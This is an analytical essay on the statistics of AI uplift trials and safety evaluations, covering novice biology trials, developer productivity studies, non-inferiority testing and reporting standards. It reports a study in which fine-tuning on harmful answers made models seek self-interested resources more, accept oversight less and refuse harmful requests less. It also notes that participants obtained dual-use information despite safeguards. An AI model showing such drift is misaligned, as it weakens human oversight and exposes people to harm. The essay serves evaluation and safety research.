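*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger uplift in a trial with written and coding tasks. The AI data company Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks with no laboratory work, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Ten participants, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI, so each person served as their own control. Another 47 participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, either with or without AI.

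Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio, which is how they label the interval. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would give an accuracy of about 18%, while a 4.16-fold increase in accuracy would give 21%.

The effect is too large to dismiss as noise, and it appeared on seven of the eight task sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without. But most of the questions went to the same ten people. Asking these people more questions would measure their uplift more precisely, but would show little about how uplift varies among novices in general.

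The exception was a long virology design task, on which the AI group scored 53% and the control group 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this happened because they gave everyone the key scientific paper, so neither group had to search for it. If so, part of the uplift elsewhere came from AI helping people find information, and the uplift would shrink when people already have a good source.

Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. That comparison favours the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to 90 minutes on comparable sets.

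### Novices who did worse than the model

The AI models often scored higher on their own than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61% and 42%. Novices could therefore have improved their scores by copying the models' answers more often. Zhang and colleagues found that greater deference to the models was associated with better performance.

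On these tasks, measured uplift understates how much the same models could help someone who used them better. This is a form of elicitation gap, in which participants don't draw out everything the models can do. The models' benchmark scores without a user could be a better guide to what a more skilled user would achieve, at least when the whole task is to produce an answer.

Assisted novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, scoring 28% compared with 21% for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add value on less structured questions. The gap may also have arisen because a few participants found questions from this test posted in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

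The study's result on safeguards needs similar care. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information (information that could serve both good and harmful purposes). This figure counts participants whose written comments gave no indication of difficulty, so it would include someone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. The researchers also coded about a quarter of participants in the AI condition as mentioning refusals.

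### How both results can hold

Noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two trials. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised core completion in the laboratory from 6.6% to about 23%, but the interval for the AI group's actual rate extends only to about 13%.

A person can succeed on a benchmark question by copying the right answer, but participants in the laboratory also had to handle cells without contaminating them, judge the cells' health by eye and repeat the work over many days. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something with one's hands.

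The measured uplift also depends on how much time participants have. A control participant had at most an hour and a half for many of the benchmark questions, while the internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks and unlimited attempts. If 80% of people eventually find a workable method online, even perfect advice can increase that number by at most a quarter. AI might still save them a lot of time, as it seems to have done in cell culture.

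Novices also had to work out what to ask the model and which facts to include when an experiment failed, whereas benchmark questions come with the relevant facts and a clear request. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture of a sample could have helped a model diagnose a problem. METR notes that these trials measure the model's ability and the user's skill together, and that outsiders may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

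The benchmark result is good evidence that AI can give novices knowledge they lack. The laboratory result is good evidence that, in mid-2025, this knowledge was not enough to make most novices competent in eight weeks. Neither trial tested experts working with AI, or novices who had both AI and months of practice.

### When people choose whether to use AI

Within the AI group, Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI use and success at cell culture. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval for the odds ratio from 0.71 to 2.73. The amount of use was also not randomly assigned, so the comparison could be biased in either direction. Struggling participants might ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit, or keen and able ones might, which would exaggerate it.

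In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced software developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and they still believed afterwards that it had. Surveying them would therefore have wrongly suggested that AI sped up their work.

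In METR's follow-up, self-selection was a problem even with random assignment. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without it. In early 2026, METR concluded that the new data probably understated how much AI was speeding developers up, and it began to change the study's design.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for 50 of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer keeps 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up out of a trial, the trial will show a saving of only 14% on the remaining 70. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those 70 tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

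The same thing could happen in biology. Active Site excluded anyone who refused random assignment, as such trials must, so every participant had accepted a 50% chance of spending eight weeks without AI. As more people come to depend on AI, those willing to accept that chance may be the ones who benefit least from AI. Estimated uplift could then fall or stay flat while true uplift rises. Trials can partly guard against this by recording who declines and why. They can also compare a new model with an older one so that nobody has to work without AI, but that comparison measures only the gain over the older model.

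## Designs and sample sizes that a safety claim needs

Active Site's trial did not show that AI helped novices complete the core tasks, but it also did not rule out a doubling of their success rate. Researchers need different tests, and usually different sample sizes, to show that AI helps and to rule out an effect that large.

To show that unlearning or safety training worked, a developer needs a superiority test, in which the researcher checks whether the data are inconsistent with an effect of zero. A developer who claims that a model gives no dangerous uplift has to show that any effect is tolerably small. This requires a non-inferiority test, in which the researcher fixes a margin in advance and checks whether the data are inconsistent with an effect that large. The name comes from medicine, where companies use such tests to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

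### Showing an effect and ruling one out

A superiority test that finds nothing is no substitute for a non-inferiority test. Suppose that an uplift of 6.6 percentage points or more would be dangerous. One trial estimates uplift with a 90% interval from −3 to 4 points, and another with an interval from −5 to 9 points. Neither trial found significant uplift, but only the one with the narrower interval ruled out a dangerous amount. A trial with an interval from 1 to 5 points would show that the model helps people and also that it helps by less than the margin. (Each end of a 90% interval corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level.)

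The same formula gives the number of people per group for both tests:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / distance²

p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The distance is the true difference between these rates in a superiority test, and the margin minus that difference in a non-inferiority test. z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, and z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level or 1.645 for a one-sided test at the same level.

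The table applies the formula to the 6.6% success rate of Active Site's internet group, where a doubling is a rise of 6.6 percentage points.

| Aim | True success rate with AI | Test | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a doubling | 13.2% | Two-sided, 5% | about 320 |
| Detect a doubling | 13.2% | Two-sided, 0.5% | about 540 |
| Rule out a doubling | 6.6% (no effect) | One-sided, 5% | about 175 |
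| Rule out a doubling | 6.6% (no effect) | One-sided, 0.5% | about 330 |
| Rule out a doubling | 8.7% (a modest effect) | One-sided, 5% | about 430 |

The figure of 175 is lower than 320 because the test is one-sided and because success rates of 6.6% in both groups produce less noise than rates of 6.6% and 13.2%. The lower figure also depends on AI having no effect. If AI multiplies the success rate by 1.32, as Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate suggests, the true effect is closer to the margin and the trial needs about 430 people per group.

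The formula also assumes that nobody drops out and that participants don't affect one another's results. It relies on a normal approximation, which is rough when a group of 175 has only about 12 successes. A margin of 6.6 points is a doubling only if the control group's true rate is 6.6%. To rule out a doubling (a risk ratio of 2) whatever the control rate turns out to be, a trial analysed on the usual logarithmic scale needs about 365 people per group.

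A non-inferiority test removes the advantage that small studies give to a developer who wants to report no uplift. With 77 people per group and no true effect, a trial would rule out an uplift as large as the 6.6-point margin only about half the time. But careless trials still favour the developer because they can understate uplift. If a fifth of the control group secretly uses AI and a fifth of the AI group never does, the measured uplift will be only about 60% of the true uplift, or about 4 points instead of 6.6. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing people by assigned group as the main analysis and, as a check, estimating the effect among those who followed their assignment. To support a claim of no dangerous uplift, both results should be below the margin.

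A trial may also find no difference because the task was too hard for anyone. Researchers could check for this by adding a small group that gets help known to work, such as a tested protocol and a coach. If that group does no better than the others, the trial was unlikely to detect uplift from AI.

Kelly and colleagues want new claims about AI's effects on people to have a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05, because early studies set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse the data. This stricter threshold makes a superiority test for dangerous uplift more likely to miss a real danger, but it makes a non-inferiority test less likely to give false reassurance.

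### Who should set the margin

A margin should depend on how much harm it would allow. If 1,000 people attempted something dangerous, an uplift of 6.6 percentage points would mean 66 more successes, which could be tolerable for minor fraud but intolerable for a pathogen. Choosing the margin is a judgement about acceptable risk, and the developer has a commercial interest in a wide one. Anthropic set the thresholds for its own uplift trials and changed one between trials.

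Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run or were running uplift studies. Some suggested choosing the threshold that matters by scientific consensus or by consulting interested parties. One proposed asking subject experts and decision-makers, before a study starts, what its possible results would imply for the real world. Parry and colleagues' survey of forecasters shows that this is feasible.

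A regulator or an independent panel is therefore better placed than the developer to set the margin, and should publish it before the trial. The developer would supply technical information. The outside body may choose a margin too small for any trial to test. For example, ruling out an uplift of 1 percentage point from a base of 6.6% would take about 7,600 people per group, even if AI had no effect. If only a margin that small is acceptable, the developer has to rely on safeguards or other evidence instead of a trial.

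The margin also needs a fixed reference point. If the limit were 2 points above the previous release, ten releases could add almost 20 points of uplift. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees calls this kind of gradual shift a "boiling frog" problem.

### Using a score from before the trial

Researchers can often reduce the number of people they need by testing everyone before the trial. Suppose they assign people to groups at random, and scores before and after the trial have the same variance and correlate at r within each group. The table gives the variance of the estimated effect under three analyses, relative to comparing final scores alone. The required sample size changes in the same proportion.

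| Analysis | Formula | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Change from first to final score | 2(1 − r) | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Final scores, adjusted for first scores | 1 − r² | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

Randomly formed groups will usually differ a little in their first scores. Using change scores subtracts all of that difference from the final result, although only a fraction r of it is expected to persist. When the correlation r is below 0.5, this adds more noise than it removes. Adjusting for first scores subtracts only the fraction r, so in a reasonably large trial it is never worse than using change scores or final scores alone. Kelly and colleagues recommend adjustment and advise collecting the first scores before assigning anyone to a group.

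Adjusting for first scores helps less when success is rare. If 6.6% of people succeed and first scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation between first score and success can't exceed about 0.52, even if the highest scorers are exactly the people who succeed. Adjustment could then reduce the required sample size by at most 27%.

In a randomised trial, all three analyses estimate the same effect. If people choose whether to use AI, the analyses can disagree however large the study is. The psychologist Frederic Lord described this problem, now known as Lord's paradox, in 1967. Suppose people who chose AI average 60 points on both tests, people who did not choose it average 40 on both, and the two tests correlate at r = 0.5. Change scores show no benefit from AI. Adjusting for first-test scores gives an expected gap of only 10 points on the second test, half the original gap, so the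 other 10 points are counted as a benefit of AI.

Both calculations are correct, but they depend on different assumptions about what would have happened without AI. If the AI users were a stable group of more skilled people, they would have stayed 20 points ahead without it, and change scores give the right answer. If people took up AI because they happened to do well on the first test, regression to the mean would have narrowed the gap, and adjusting for first-test scores gives the right answer. The scores alone cannot show which assumption holds. The same problem arises when an evaluator compares the effects of safety training on two models that started with different rates of misbehaviour.

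### Control models

Evaluators can copy or retrain a model, which gives them controls that are impossible with people. They can run an unchanged model twice to measure noise and train a placebo model on neutral data to measure the effect of further training alone. They can also build a positive control, a model with a known change that the test should detect.

Jerry Kaplan combined all of these in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (October 2026). Kaplan fine-tuned two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. All the answers were correct in the placebo version, while between 1% and 100% were subtly harmful in the others. Another AI model then judged whether each version declined chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required, accepted human oversight, and refused harmful requests.

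Every version answered every question twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the 95% intervals for the difference between the two sets of answers wrongly excluded zero in 2 cases for self-interest, 1 for oversight and none for harmful requests. This is slightly below the 5% error rate expected by chance. The unchanged Qwen model's scores also differed by up to 3 points between server instances, about as much as the smallest change that Kaplan's most precise comparison could detect. Evaluators should therefore run both versions on the same server instance.

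The placebo, training on correct answers, was needed to separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of training itself. With step-by-step reasoning on, the original Qwen model refused 87% of harmful requests, the placebo version 79% and the version trained entirely on harmful answers 62%. The placebo version therefore showed 8 points of the 25-point fall without any harmful content. Those 8 points are within the noise, but placebo training lowered refusals by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off.

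The series of harmful shares was the positive control. The table gives the change in how often Qwen declined self-interested options, in percentage points relative to the placebo version.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, Kaplan could bound the change at a 75% harmful share to within 3 points of zero, excluding server differences. This is a good non-inferiority result by the usual standards, except that Kaplan did not fix a margin in advance. But the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off, so the result applies only with reasoning on, and companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money.

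A little reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall at a 75% harmful share from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. A ceiling effect also contributes, because reasoning raised even the placebo version from 84% to 97%, but this effect is too small to explain a 30-point difference.

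In Kaplan's preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the overall score hardly changed, but the self-interest score worsened by about 18 points. To avoid selection bias, Kaplan then wrote 30 new questions on self-interest, and the estimated change fell to 12 points.

Kaplan also retrained a few versions with another seed. The two Qwen versions changed by −1.2 and −2.3 points at a 75% harmful share, and by −12.1 and −12.4 points at 100%. The agreement is encouraging, but two runs are far too few to estimate how much training runs vary.

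An evaluator who uses an AI judge to compare a model before and after training still needs people to label answers from both versions, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Kaplan argues, less convincingly, that the judge's biases cancel in this comparison, and cites repeated runs of unchanged models as direct evidence. Those runs show only that the judge treats two sets of similar answers alike. Kaplan and an AI assistant checked 60 replies, of which Kaplan labelled 20.

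The table below lists a minimum design for each kind of capability difference. The sample sizes assume 80% power and independent units, so they would need to be larger if the questions or scenarios are related.

| Capability delta | Unit to replicate | Controls | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | Training runs for a claim about a method; questions for a claim about one finished model | The same procedure applied to neutral data; a model that never saw the material, retrained in the same way | About 10 runs to detect an effect as large as the standard deviation between runs; about 1,300 four-option questions to show that a guessing model is within 3 points of chance |
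| Elicitation gap | Questions, with several elicitation methods | The default test run again; a model with a known hidden ability | About 1,300 paired questions for a 3-point gap, if the two conditions differ on 15% of questions |
| Safety training | Scenarios, plus training runs for a claim about a method | The original model run again; a placebo model; scenarios unlike the training data | About 1,050 scenarios per version to distinguish failure rates of 1% and 0.1%; 3,000 without a failure to show a rate below 0.1% |
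| Uplift | People | A group with the internet or an older model; a group with help known to work | About 320 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%; about 175 to rule one out if there is no effect |

### Describing behaviour or testing for an effect

Few uplift studies come near those numbers. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study that splits 110 people evenly between two groups has 80% power only for effects of at least 0.53 standard deviations. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4, which requires about 170 to 300 people per group at their stricter significance level.

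Some researchers think that uplift studies should not aim for statistical power. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. They had three days to insert a piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce proinsulin, a harmless protein.

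Of the five people in each group, three with o1 and one without it finished on the first attempt. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without it had finished. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without. With groups of five, the numbers of successes would have to differ by at least four for the difference to be statistically significant. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups.

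Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure, for formal hypothesis tests to make sense. They would rather record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. An observation they made while preparing the study supports this approach. An earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. This suggested a possible safeguard, in which models refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

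A study can still estimate the effect of AI when results vary between people, but it needs a larger sample. A description of ten people cannot support a claim that uplift is below a given margin. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose setting the sample size at 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the rule gives an AI group of about 100 people, which is meant to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including even one such success. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 people.

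They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if AI helps a lot, because detecting a rise from 1% to 21% takes about 35 people per group, compared with about 95 for a rise from 40% to 60%. But if AI only doubles a success rate of 1%, the trial needs about 2,300 people per group. Dividing the task into independent segments, as they propose, reduces the risk of missing such a small effect, because people who fail one segment can still attempt the next.

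The Active Site researcher, writing for METR, argues for running large trials about twice a year. At the same cost per participant as Active Site's trial (about $12,400), a trial with 175 people per group would cost about $4.3 million and one with 320 per group about $7.9 million. The real costs would probably be lower, since the researcher reports that most of the expense is fixed. AI companies could pool the funding, or government institutes could run the trials. The researcher considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a bigger obstacle than money.

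Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but Active Site's trial took more than a year to prepare and run. The proposal therefore works only when a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. It does not work for a model whose parameters anyone can download. Trials with experts on novel weapons would also be much harder to run than trials with novices, because suitable experts are scarce and success is harder to define.

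These positions overlap, because Romero-Severson and colleagues also want large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, that researchers could use to build cheaper tests. A small descriptive study is good for finding out what a large trial should measure, but without the large trial, a developer has little basis for saying how much uplift a model gives.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Researchers who follow Kelly and colleagues' 33 guidelines register a study in advance, name a single main outcome and state in the abstract whether the study tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence (a difference within a margin in both directions). Stating the type of test would prevent a company from presenting an inconclusive superiority test as proof of safety. The guidelines are demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are more reliable.

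The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues were mostly concerned with problems other than statistical power. A larger sample would not fix two of these problems, model updates during a study and cheating by control groups. During one practitioner's cybersecurity study, a developer's update made the model refuse more requests. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers could guarantee access to a fixed version for the whole study, among other possible solutions. To limit cheating, practitioners suggested restricted laptops and an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit without penalty that they used AI.

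Company reports often leave out even the basic design of their studies. One practitioner asked of the uplift studies in model cards, "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard with 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Under this standard, developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and when they chose those scores. They should also report the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores, what evidence would overturn their conclusions and how long they had to interpret the results before release. If details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can review them and add a statement to the report.

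STREAM covers uplift studies only in an appendix, which provisionally advises researchers to state what their study does and does not have the statistical power to show. The standard rates how clearly a company reports a test, not how good the test is, so a company could get full marks for a study that is much too small. The checklist includes the uncertainty in scores but has no separate item for the uncertainty in the difference between them. A report that bases a safety claim on a capability difference should add an uncertainty interval for that difference and the margin the interval has to stay within.
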